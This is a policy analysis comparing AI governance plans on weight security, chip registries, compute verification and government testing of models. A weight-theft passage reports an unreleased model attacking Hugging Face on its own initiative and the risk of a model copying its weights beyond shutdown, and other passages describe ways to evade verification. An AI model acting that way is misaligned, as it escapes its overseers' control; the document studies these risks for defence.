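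Other critics think the proposal is too weak and want strict rules now, either as a precaution or because they believe regulators can anticipate the dangers. Winter and Bullock answer that governments are poor at such predictions. For example, California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run behind a leading model. Winter and Bullock add that a treaty against advanced AI has no realistic chance of adoption soon, so people who want one should support preparation in the meantime. Bullock concludes that "under most worldviews, radical optionality is preferable to the status quo".

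This is a claim of robustness in the weaker sense, since it compares the proposal only with doing nothing. It also assumes that preparation does not replace stronger action. Supporters of a halt might reasonably fear that politicians would set up a testing agency and consider the matter settled.

Winter and Bullock also say that their approach suits both Aschenbrenner, who expected a government-run AI project, and Buterin, who wants to avoid centralised control. They argue that Aschenbrenner's project would go better with informed officials and qualified staff, and that the approach serves Buterin's aim because a government with good alternatives is less likely to take over AI development in a panic. The second argument is weaker, because the same staff and information would also make a takeover easier to carry out.

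### The 23 low-regret recommendations

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support the development of tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI systems. The Institute for Progress assessed their case in a report that August. It recommended 23 preparatory measures, which its staff also presented in a shorter article (Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*). They are not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks, so they looked for measures that meet five criteria:

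1. Target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. Slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
3. Impose low costs, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely.
4. Avoid systematically putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. Avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

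In the list below, CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body.

| Area | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Transparency | (1) Companies publish information on automated AI research; (2) Congress requires disclosure of risk management, incidents and intended model behaviour, and protects whistleblowers |
| State capacity | (3) At least $84 million a year for CAISI; (4) clear roles for each agency; (5) better intelligence on foreign AI and on threats to American companies |
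| Risk management | (6) CAISI guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities |
| Verification | (7) A consortium of CAISI and industry; (8) hardware for experiments; (9) prizes; (10) a fully verifiable data centre; (11) federal research programmes; (12) intelligence monitoring of foreign compute |
| Resilience | (13) Cybersecurity; (14) defences against biological threats |
| Competition with China | (15) Tighter controls on chipmaking equipment; (16) tighter controls on chips; (17) action against companies that train models on the outputs of American ones; (18) records of chip sales; (19) security guidelines for model weights; (20) more electricity; (21) more data centres |
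| Diplomacy | (22) Joint guidelines and verification work with China; (23) cooperation between national AI institutes |

Like Winter and Bullock, Fist and colleagues fear that an unprepared government would respond to public alarm with crude measures, such as a ban on data centres. They go further by proposing when to act. If AI research crossed a danger threshold set in advance, the government would encourage companies to move staff and chips into safety research, defences or useful products. But they give only examples of possible thresholds, so the hardest choice, which thresholds to use, remains open.

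Only the third criterion, how a measure would turn out if the danger never came, tests for low regret. The resilience measures do well on it because secure software and early detection of epidemics are useful even without any advance in AI. None of the criteria covers how a measure would turn out in the futures that rival planners expect. For example, more electricity and data centres would be valuable if AI spreads slowly, but if alignment is very hard, they would add to the compute that has to be controlled in a halt.

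Several of the measures are also based on the assumption that the United States will be the one to benefit. Fist and colleagues estimate that America leads China by about eight months and could extend that lead to more than two years, which would give it time to manage the dangers and more leverage in negotiations. Those advantages depend on America using the time to proceed cautiously and on how China reacts. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that a country bidding for dominance would provoke sabotage. A Chinese planner would probably count the export controls as a loss in every column of the table.

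## Protecting model weights from theft

Five of the eight plans call for weight security, but the term covers anything from stricter passwords to researchers living on a guarded site. How far the five agree depends on what each plan is meant to protect and from which thieves.

### What a thief gains

Producing a leading model's weights takes expensive compute, large datasets and methods that few people know. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that someone who steals the weights needs none of these. The thief needs only the model's architecture (its basic structure, which the weights may reveal) and chips to run the model. At the time, GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running a trained model cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so.

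Theft also ends the developer's control over the stolen copy. The developer can refuse dangerous requests, monitor users and close accounts only for the copies it runs itself, and it can't recall a stolen one.

A model might even steal its own weights. Fist and colleagues describe a recent incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model attacked the AI infrastructure company Hugging Face on its own initiative. OpenAI could deactivate the model because it was still running on OpenAI's servers. Fist and colleagues worry that a future model could copy its weights to rented servers, where no one could reliably shut it down.

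Theft of model weights becomes more serious as AI systems take over AI research, because a government that stole a model capable of doing that research could use it to improve the government's own models.

### Weights, secrets and outputs

A rival can get much of a model's value without stealing its weights, either by learning how the developer trained it or by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

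| What the rival takes | What it provides | What the rival still needs | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A working model | Chips to run it | Isolated servers and limits on outgoing data |
| Algorithmic secrets | Better methods for building many models | Chips, data and skilled engineers | Vetting staff and dividing knowledge among them |
| Outputs | Training material for an imitation | A model to train and access to the original | Spotting and blocking suspicious customers |

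Algorithmic secrets can be worth more than any one model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But a training method is little use to someone who can't afford to train a model. Terrorists would therefore usually gain more from weights, while a rival state or company could gain a lot from either.

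Secret training methods are also much harder to guard than weights, partly because they take up so little space. The weights of a leading model can take up terabytes. If a company limited the connection out of its server room to 10 kilobytes a second, copying one terabyte would take more than three years, but sending a three-kilobyte note explaining a new training method would take a third of a second. An engineer could also remember the method and tell someone outside the company.

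Companies can keep weights on a few servers, but researchers need to discuss their methods to improve them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend dividing secrets into compartments, so that no employee knows them all. Their highest level of protection bans remote work on the secrets, restricts travel and includes living quarters on site. It also bars staff from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, although AI research often advances by combining ideas from different areas. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that such rules would be costly, but disagreed about whether protecting the secrets was worth the cost.

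Distillation calls for different defences, because the rival can be a paying customer. RAND's measures for protecting weights include limits on how often one account can query a model, but even an isolated server has to send answers to its users. Fist and colleagues want legal protection for companies that share information about suspicious customers. They also want tighter chip controls to keep rivals to smaller models, which learn less from a large model's outputs. They cite an industry estimate that stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models would add about seven months to an American lead of about eight months.

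### The five security levels

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that each should stop. The measures are cumulative.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
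| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights, a programme against insider threats |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

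Companies following SL4 would assume that attackers know of flaws in ordinary software that its makers have not discovered, so they would have to build the most important protections into hardware. They would use confidential computing, in which a chip keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected area. They would also vet investors, ban personal devices near the servers and prioritize preventing leaks over other goals.

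At SL5, companies would disconnect the stored weights from outside networks, supervise everyone who enters the facility and accept that urgent repairs may be delayed. Even then, RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies and security specialists, is turning this level into a detailed standard. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. A company following the standard would keep its weights in enclaves, each inside a single building, and run only code that it had tested and signed there. A physical limit on outgoing data would prevent a quick theft even if every other protection failed.

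That limit would also slow legitimate work. Staff would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives, which might make training one model across several sites infeasible. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether a private company can vet employees well enough without government help.

They do not expect companies to adopt all this immediately. They aim to make sure that by 2028 or 2029 a company could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Secure buildings and chips take years to design, so starting early keeps SL5 possible, and having that option is valuable even to a company that never needs it. IFP likewise proposes work on hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations to keep SL5 available, and considers each action worthwhile on its own.

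The evidence for the higher levels is weaker than for the lower ones. RAND based its levels largely on interviews with 32 experts, who broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to normal work.

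### What a secure data centre would cost

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that operators could build an SL5 facility with existing technology. The 2026 conclusion is about a much simpler task, because the facility would only run finished models, with fixed software, few connections and tightly restricted access. RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these limits make them unsuitable for many other purposes.

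Fist and colleagues report that RAND estimates a cost of $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for an enterprise-scale version. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, American companies plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centres, so even the larger estimate is small by comparison. The estimates do not cover securing the training and research that produce a model, and the main drawback of securing those may be slower work.

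### Where the companies stand

No leading company has shown publicly that it meets SL4, and outside estimates range from SL2 to SL3. In an undated talk, *Security*, Thiergart guessed that most were finishing SL2 or reaching SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Google DeepMind claimed SL2 and guesses that OpenAI was slightly above it. It also criticises Anthropic for narrowing its own security standard shortly before having to meet it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts the leading companies at roughly SL3.

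SL3 is therefore a reasonable estimate, though generous for some companies. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026. The breach shows how outsiders can get in through a supplier, although using a model is not the same as copying its weights. Fist and colleagues say that no commercial AI data centre is close to SL5 and that well-resourced state hackers can already steal weights.

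Companies have limited reason to go further by themselves, because they would pay for the extra protection and be slowed down by it, while much of the benefit would go to the public. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts and recommend that governments invest in measures that no single company can justify commercially and share secret intelligence about threats. Some of the team disclose that they work for security firms that could profit from these recommendations. RAND's 2024 report also expected SL5 to need government help, but the two works share authors, including a co-founder of one of those firms, so the report is not independent support. NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted guidelines for AI data centres.

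No level of security guarantees that model weights won't be stolen, so governments also need a plan for responding to a theft. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that any government-run project write such a plan in advance.

### Why the plans want it

Supporters of a race want to keep a lead, but an American advantage of eight months, or even two years, would disappear if China could copy the best model. Aschenbrenner's and the White House's plans therefore need protection against a capable state, which means security level SL4 or SL5.

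Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep dangerous models from terrorists. Under RAND's definitions, security level 3 (SL3) should be enough for that. SL5 could block the sabotage that their deterrence plan relies on, but SL4 might not, because a state's top-priority operations could still get through.

In the plans from MIRI and the AI Futures Project, weight security helps enforce a halt or slowdown. Inspectors can monitor the chips in a licensed data centre, but someone with stolen weights could run the model on hidden chips elsewhere. Under an agreement between the United States and China, weights would need protection against the most capable states, because either government might try to steal them.

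### The case against SL5

The AI Futures Project also published an argument that strong security could backfire. Marsh's guest post, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, lists SL5 data centres among five policies that others support but Marsh is unsure about. Most of the group's staff tentatively agreed with the post, though it was not an official position.

Marsh accepts that SL5 would massively reduce the risk of theft, but worries that it would also hide progress, because "bad security is kind of like transparency". If spies can't get into a company, other governments may not notice that its AI systems have begun to improve themselves rapidly.

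But it is a poor kind of transparency, because foreign intelligence services may learn about a breakthrough before the public does. Governments could instead require companies to disclose their progress while keeping the weights secure. Marsh's worry is therefore a good argument against introducing SL5 without disclosure, but a weaker one against SL5 itself. The worry applies more strongly to the deterrence plan, because rivals need to see one another's progress and may not trust official disclosures.

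Marsh also argues that security could speed up the race, because developers have less reason to build a model they expect rivals to steal. There is little sign of this restraint so far, since companies are spending heavily on new models even though state hackers can probably steal them. The argument may apply better to a government deciding whether to fund a national project, because the government would be paying for a lead over other countries.

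Strong security can also make an agreement harder to check. Fist and colleagues note that some devices for verifying how a data centre uses its chips would give attackers, or the AI models inside, another way to breach the centre's security. They recommend separate pilot facilities for SL5 and for full verification. A treaty that required both in one building would have to compromise between security and verification.

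### Closed weights, open research

The plans disagree more sharply about research. Aschenbrenner wanted companies to protect algorithmic secrets as well as weights, whereas Plan A would have them publish nearly all their research. Under Plan A, anyone could see what an AI researcher sees and run the same experiments, but even the researchers could not copy the weights.

Ajeya Cotra of METR supports this idea, known as total research transparency, after working on a report about the risk of companies losing control of their AI. METR had to ask the companies specific questions and justify each one by its relevance to that risk. It could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, so it had little chance of finding dangers that nobody had anticipated. The companies could also withhold information from publication, and for months only a few METR staff could discuss everything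 they had learned.

Cotra argues that open research would let outside scientists look for problems without knowing in advance what would matter. Rules would be easier to enforce, because researchers at competing companies could see when a developer broke the spirit of a vague rule. Openness would also make it harder for a company to train a hidden loyalty to itself into a model that governments rely on.

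Cotra concedes that companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead. Cotra thinks governments are likely to achieve, at most, a more limited system based on independent auditors.

One commenter on Plan A objected that people could use published techniques to make already released models dangerous. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that some methods for improving a finished model are cheap enough for a small team, or even one person, to apply to public weights. Plan A's chip controls would do little to prevent this, because the work needs few chips. Another commenter pointed out that governments can't reverse publication if it proves to be a mistake. Both objections are weaker if reviewers can hold back the most dangerous methods, but the reviewers would need to recognise the danger before publication.

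### Models that anyone can download

Supporters of open weights want developers to let anyone download, study and adapt their models. Fist and colleagues mention a letter led by Nvidia, the chip designer, that defended open weights as a form of open science. They value open science, but point out that a company can publish its research without publishing its weights. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting powerful AI to a few companies creates single points of failure.

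Open release and weight security can coexist if they apply to different models. RAND excludes public models from its security measures, because securing one copy is pointless when anyone can download another. It recommends that developers decide whether to release a model based on whether its risks justify controlling access. In its Action Plan, the White House encourages open-weight models and also asks for security against theft.

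The disagreement is therefore mainly about which models are too dangerous to release, and protecting those may only delay the spread of their capabilities. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, most of the leading publicly known Chinese models have open weights. If the American lead stays at about eight months, anyone may be able within a year to download a model as capable as a stolen one. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, similarly concludes that controls can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently. Sytsma thinks that controlling whatever turns a model into actual harm matters more in the long run.

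### The version that is shared

All five plans that call for weight security are compatible with SL3 for the most capable closed models. They are probably compatible with SL4 as well, although SL4 would make it harder for rivals to monitor one another, which the deterrence plan requires them to do. The plans differ on SL5, secrecy about research methods, and ending open releases.

Agreement is therefore firmest on SL3, a level that some leading companies may already have reached. SL3 would still be a real improvement for any company at SL2, and it would help keep models from criminals and terrorists. But it would not reliably stop a state such as China, the thief that supporters of a race most fear. An international slowdown would also have to guard against theft by such states.

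## Tracking AI chips and verifying their use

Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it, and a country that wants to train its own model needs many more. Four of the eight plans call for chip tracking. The term covers four different abilities, and a government can have one without the others.

| What the government can do | Main methods | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Know who bought a chip | Sales records, customer checks | Partly in use |
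| Know where it is now | Signal-delay checks, inspections, satellite images | Inspection is possible now; automatic checks are at an early stage |
| Know what it computes | Power readings, network taps, re-running samples of work | Early research, few working prototypes |
| Stop it | Expiring licences, remote switches, cutting the power | Crude methods only |

All four are easier because so few factories make the chips. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

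### Who bought the chips

Marsh defines a chip registry as a database of AI chips above a certain power, with the location and owner of each. The simplest place to start is the factory, where the chipmaker records every chip and its buyer. The buyer then reports any resale, and a government agency collects the records. The Institute for Progress wants the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, to keep such a registry.

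Some of the paperwork for tracking chips is already required. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the Trump administration introduced rules in January 2026 that require chipmakers to verify who their customers are and prove that those customers verify their own customers. The rules are part of a policy on selling certain chips to China.

Sales records can reveal that chips are missing, but not where they went. If a factory has shipped a million chips and the registered owners can produce only 970,000, inspectors know that 30,000 are missing. The records fail if the buyer is a front for someone else, or if the chips changed hands before anyone kept records. To find older chips, Marsh suggests that the government use its intelligence agencies abroad and its powers to demand information from companies at home. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International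 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, adds power consumption data, whistleblowers and inspections on demand.

### Where the chips are now

No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result, and the server times the exchange. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away along the cable.

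Detours and slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Several servers in different places can narrow down its location. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect an accuracy of tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country.

The method depends on the secret key staying in the chip. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave it in a cheap device in the permitted country and move the chip elsewhere. The draft treaty points out that owners could also decline to update their chips' software. A chip that stops responding may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken or in storage.

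Inspectors can settle some of these cases by counting chips and fitting seals and tamper-evident cameras. Intelligence agencies can search for undeclared data centres by looking for buildings with high power use and heat output. This works best for large sites. A smuggler could spread the chips over many small sites, although the chips would then be harder to use together.

### What the chips compute

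A government may know where every chip in a data centre is without knowing whether the chips are training a new model or running a finished one (inference). The difference matters because most proposed agreements would restrict training but not ordinary use.

The least intrusive method is to measure a data centre's power use and network traffic. Training makes thousands of chips work in step, which produces a different pattern from answering customers' questions. An operator who knows which patterns inspectors look for could disguise training by running filler work.

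Network taps provide stronger evidence. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping every cable between a data centre and the outside world. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a similar design, which works roughly as follows:

1. The taps compute a short digital fingerprint of all the data that enter or leave.
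2. The operator stores the data. The auditor receives only the fingerprints, which do not reveal the contents.
3. Later, the auditor picks some records at random, and the operator has to send the data behind them to a secure computer.
4. That computer compares the data with the fingerprints, in case the operator has altered anything.
5. It re-runs the declared program on the recorded input and compares the result with the recorded output. The auditor learns only what the two sides agreed to disclose, such as whether the results match.

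Random sampling reduces the amount of computation the auditor has to repeat. Suppose the auditor re-runs one record in every thousand. An operator with a single false record would almost certainly escape, but one with 5,000 false records would have a 99.3% chance of being caught. Training a large model takes far more computation than an operator could hide in a few records. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which describes another version of the same design, therefore requires that any cheating be either very likely to be detected or too small to matter.

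The same program can give slightly different results on different runs, so the operator has to use exactly repeatable software or record extra detail. A match proves only that the operator ran the declared program, and someone still has to judge whether that program is training in disguise. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps at the edge of a site would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Taps between the machines inside it are harder because much more data flows there.

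The chips themselves could also provide evidence of how they are used. Nvidia already sells chips that can produce signed statements about the software they are running, and the Institute for Progress wants more secure versions. But a Chinese inspector might suspect an American chipmaker of giving the US government the means to forge those statements. Another proposal is to let an AI system read the secret data, report only whether the operator broke the agreement, and then have its memory erased. The two governments would first have to agree on an AI system they both trust.

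A cruder option is to make training impractical. During training, racks of chips constantly exchange huge updates, whereas a chatbot sends and receives little more than text. Engineers could remove the fast links between racks and regularly wipe the chips' memory, which would leave the data centre practical only for inference. Marsh wants the US government to prepare a kit for this, along with a few thousand vetted installers and auditors. In an early test, wiping one rack took engineers about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Researchers are also developing ways to train models with much less communication, which would make removing the fast links less effective.

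All of these methods still require judgement. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that a person has to decide whether an odd reading is an accounting error or "the edge of a covert project".

### How a government could stop them

A government can shut down a data centre on its own territory by cutting off the power, but stopping a rival's chips is much harder. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a signed message from an authority. Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips in any licensed data centre, and would use simpler switches until the technology is ready.

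Such a switch would not work on older chips, which would lack the check, and engineers might find a way to remove the check from newer ones. A hacker might also steal the signing key and switch off computers that hospitals and banks rely on.

Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview in which Kokotajlo explains why he wants more than a switch. The world would keep building data centres during a slowdown, so if the deal then collapsed, the race would resume with perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. Plan A therefore includes mutually assured compute destruction, which would remove the data centres built since the deal.

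*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, by a critic of the AI Futures Project, objects that this would put each country's economy at the mercy of its main rival. China might use the threat in an unrelated quarrel, especially if its economy depended less on AI. Nuclear deterrence benefits from radar that can detect a missile launch, but experts would probably disagree about whether a rival's AI research had become dangerous. The plan has no procedure for settling such a dispute before one side uses the switch, and in the scenario the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other.

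One of the plan's authors replied that better proposals were welcome and that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the current situation. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why either government would accept the risk.

### How far the technology has come

The Institute for Progress says that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification, even by optimistic measures, and it considers none of the main methods mature. By comparison, America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

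*All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* calls verification an orphaned problem because influential people have noticed it, but nobody has agreed on the next steps or who should take them. The Institute for Progress says that most of the promising methods do not yet have working prototypes.

Supporters of Plan A think the remaining work is manageable. Alexander, who has recommended grants to organisations building the monitoring technology, says in Astral Codex Ten that it could be ready in one to two years. According to the 80,000 Hours summary of the plan, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, plus 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. Ten billion dollars is about 1.5% of what the American companies are spending this year, so money is a smaller obstacle than the shortage of people and the lack of testing against determined cheats.

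The Institute for Progress proposes an AI Verification Consortium to deal with both. Led jointly by CAISI and the industry, it would distribute grants, set deadlines and give researchers access to hardware. A single rack-scale system can cost more than $3 million, and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions.

The consortium would also run a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about how they will use their clusters. Teams could win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught or for proving that another team had broken one. Intelligence agencies would then try to defeat the safeguards at a pilot data centre.

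The Oxford Martin AIGI, a research group on AI governance, describes its members as "cautious optimists". They doubt that companies alone will produce systems secure enough for arms control, because commercial customers demand less security than rival states do.

If two governments wanted a deal before verification technology was ready, they would have to rely on spies, large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. The Institute for Progress warns that "pacing" could then become a euphemism for pausing. A slowdown within one country is easier to enforce, because the threat of legal action may be enough.

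### One registry, opposed ends

In MIRI's treaty, the registry is a step towards a worldwide limit. Governments would find the existing chips, gather them in monitored sites and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s elsewhere. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that costs $30,000–40,000.) Training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be illegal, and runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval.

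Under these limits, someone with a permitted set of chips could carry out a run that needed approval without telling anyone. At a realistic 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second each, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach the higher threshold but only two weeks to reach the lower one.

Plan A would use the registry to make a slowdown credible. Alexander writes that America could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in audited sites. But the underlying estimate is a share of all existing chips, not just China's, which makes it a weaker assurance. The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that a competent Chinese programme, started a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving America clear proof.

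The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China. If the two countries owned all of the world's chips, China's share would be about 9%. The United States could then find 98.5% of all chips and still miss about a sixth of China's, because the remaining 1.5% could all belong to China.

The project favours the deal even if some chips are never found. It expects a covert programme to have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. It gives such a programme around a 10% chance of secretly building AI better than top human experts before 2040, and the deal about a 50% chance of dissolving or seriously weakening by then. On these figures, politics threatens the plan much more than hidden chips do, and better verification would help only to the extent that suspicion of cheating is what breaks the deal.

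Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to track chips the way governments track enriched uranium, mainly to keep the chips from terrorists. They think China might eventually do the same for its own reasons. Their deterrence plan relies on sabotage, and a list of data centres would also help a state choose its targets.

Supporters of American dominance want the registry to help stop chips from reaching China. The Institute for Progress wants tighter export controls, which could raise America's advantage in compute from tenfold to well over a hundredfold. It also wants the registry to be available to verify agreements, but China may be less willing to cooperate with a system that has been used to hold it back.

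The purpose of a registry therefore depends on how a government designs it.

| Design choice | Favours American dominance | Favours a deal or a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | A US agency | Both governments, or a joint body |
| Which chips it covers | Mainly exports and foreign sites | Everyone's, including American ones |
| Who can check it | Only the US | Each side, by inspecting the other's sites |
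| Who controls an off switch | The US, over chips it exports | Each side, over the other's chips |

Marsh suggests the United States could start a registry alone and later compare it with a Chinese one. A US registry would be a reasonable first step for all four plans, and it wouldn't require network taps or an off switch. But China would have no reason to believe an American list of American chips. The United States could make later checks easier by including its own chips from the start and regularly publishing a digital fingerprint of the list. Inspectors could then tell whether anyone had changed old entries, but not whether the list had been complete.

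The plans would disagree much sooner about an off switch. If the United States alone could turn off the chips it exports, foreign buyers would have a good reason to choose Chinese ones, and the registry would cover less of the world's compute.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

Several critics have compared Plan A's chip rules to a surveillance state. Alexander answers that the United States already regulates addictive medicines in much the same way, with registered factories, registered buyers and inspections, and has not become a dystopia. Alexander estimates that the rules would move chipmaking from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries by regulatory burden. The effect on ordinary people would be small, because phones and laptops do not contain the chips the rules cover.

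This is a good defence of sales records and factory inspections, but the stronger objection is to monitoring what the chips compute. The critic of the AI Futures Project notes that the plan would give governments physical access to AI traffic in readable form, in a future where people use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns.

Plan A promises that some consumer services will keep no record of what users write. According to the critic, however, the full guarantee would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents of compute, while up to 100 billion could run with no such guarantee. The plan has elaborate measures to stop countries from leaving the deal but nothing similar to make them respect privacy, so a government could adopt the monitoring and drop the promise.

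The project replied that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a complete shutdown, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. It added that the plan could still work if the privacy guarantee covered a much larger share of use. MIRI similarly argues that an uncontrolled race could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology.

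Both replies depend on superintelligence being close. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, would be accepting the monitoring without the danger meant to justify it. Alexander also concedes that a less idealistic government might pass the parts of Plan A that concentrate power without the parts that spread it. Fingerprints and random samples protect privacy better than giving inspectors a direct view of the traffic, so developing this method matters to people who worry about surveillance as well as to those who want a deal.

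### Chips that a registry would miss

According to the Institute for Progress, the United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI compute as China. But the United States has only about ten times as much compute available to use as China does, partly because Chinese companies have bought American chips legally, smuggled them, or ordered chips from foreign factories through intermediaries. A registry that began with next year's sales would include none of these chips.

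MIRI argues that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so the old ones will still matter even if new chips soon far outnumber them, though some people disagree. Chips made in China are a more lasting problem for an American registry, because the factories don't report to American officials. Marsh warns that an agreement will become harder to verify as China builds up its own supply chain. Inspectors could visit the Chinese factories under a joint agreement, which is a reason to prefer one to an American registry and not to wait too long for it.

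Companies can also rent chips. The White House has said that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K3 model through a cloud service on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. A registry could have listed the correct owner and location of every one of those chips without revealing the training run. To close this gap, cloud companies would have to record who rents large numbers of chips and for how long. They already have much of this information for billing, and they can often tell training from inference without reading a customer's data. A determined customer could still divide the work among several providers or rent through front companies.

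### Falling compute needs

Even a perfect registry would become less useful as training methods improve. MIRI's treaty cites a rate at which the compute needed to train a given system falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 after five years and fewer than two after ten. A single discovery can also reduce the compute needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut it by a factor of about seven. Alexander also reports that the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year.

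Ordinary devices cannot yet be used to get around the controls. The largest successful training run spread over separate locations was about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and it used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on consumer hardware would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. If production of such devices were heading for twice the present level, the plan would cap it or require manufacturers to change their chips so that they could not train AI.

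MIRI would ban research that reduces the number of chips needed to develop advanced AI, because it fears that governments would otherwise have to monitor home computers. Plan A would restrict some of that research and aim to finish alignment work before the registry lost its value. For supporters of a race, chip controls would protect the American lead for a few years, but the falling requirements would eventually let China catch up with far fewer chips.

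## Government capacity to test AI systems

Counting chips can show who is able to train a powerful model, but finding out what the model can do requires testing it. To make use of testing, a government needs staff who understand AI, access to the models, good tests, and authority to act on the results. It can have some of these without the others.

American car safety regulators crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and prescribe national standards, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) points out. CAISI and UK AISI have staff and tests, but AI companies decide whether to let them test a model before its release, and neither body can stop a release.

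### What CAISI does with a model

CAISI, which the government recently renamed CAISSI, works through voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, and its other public documents describe roughly this process:

1. Before release, the company gives CAISI access to the new model, often with the safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses dangerous requests would otherwise hide what it is able to do.
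2. CAISI tests the model for abilities that matter to national security, in a classified setting if necessary. Experts from other agencies can take part.
3. CAISI shares information with the company, which may improve the product but does not have to.
4. After release, CAISI can test the model again. It also evaluates foreign models, which companies have not submitted.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that remained unreleased.

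CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is a recent example of the fourth step. Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July. It downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It then ran nine sets of tasks. These are the results for four of them, as percentages:

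| Task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in a web browser's engine | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Rewriting software in another programming language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
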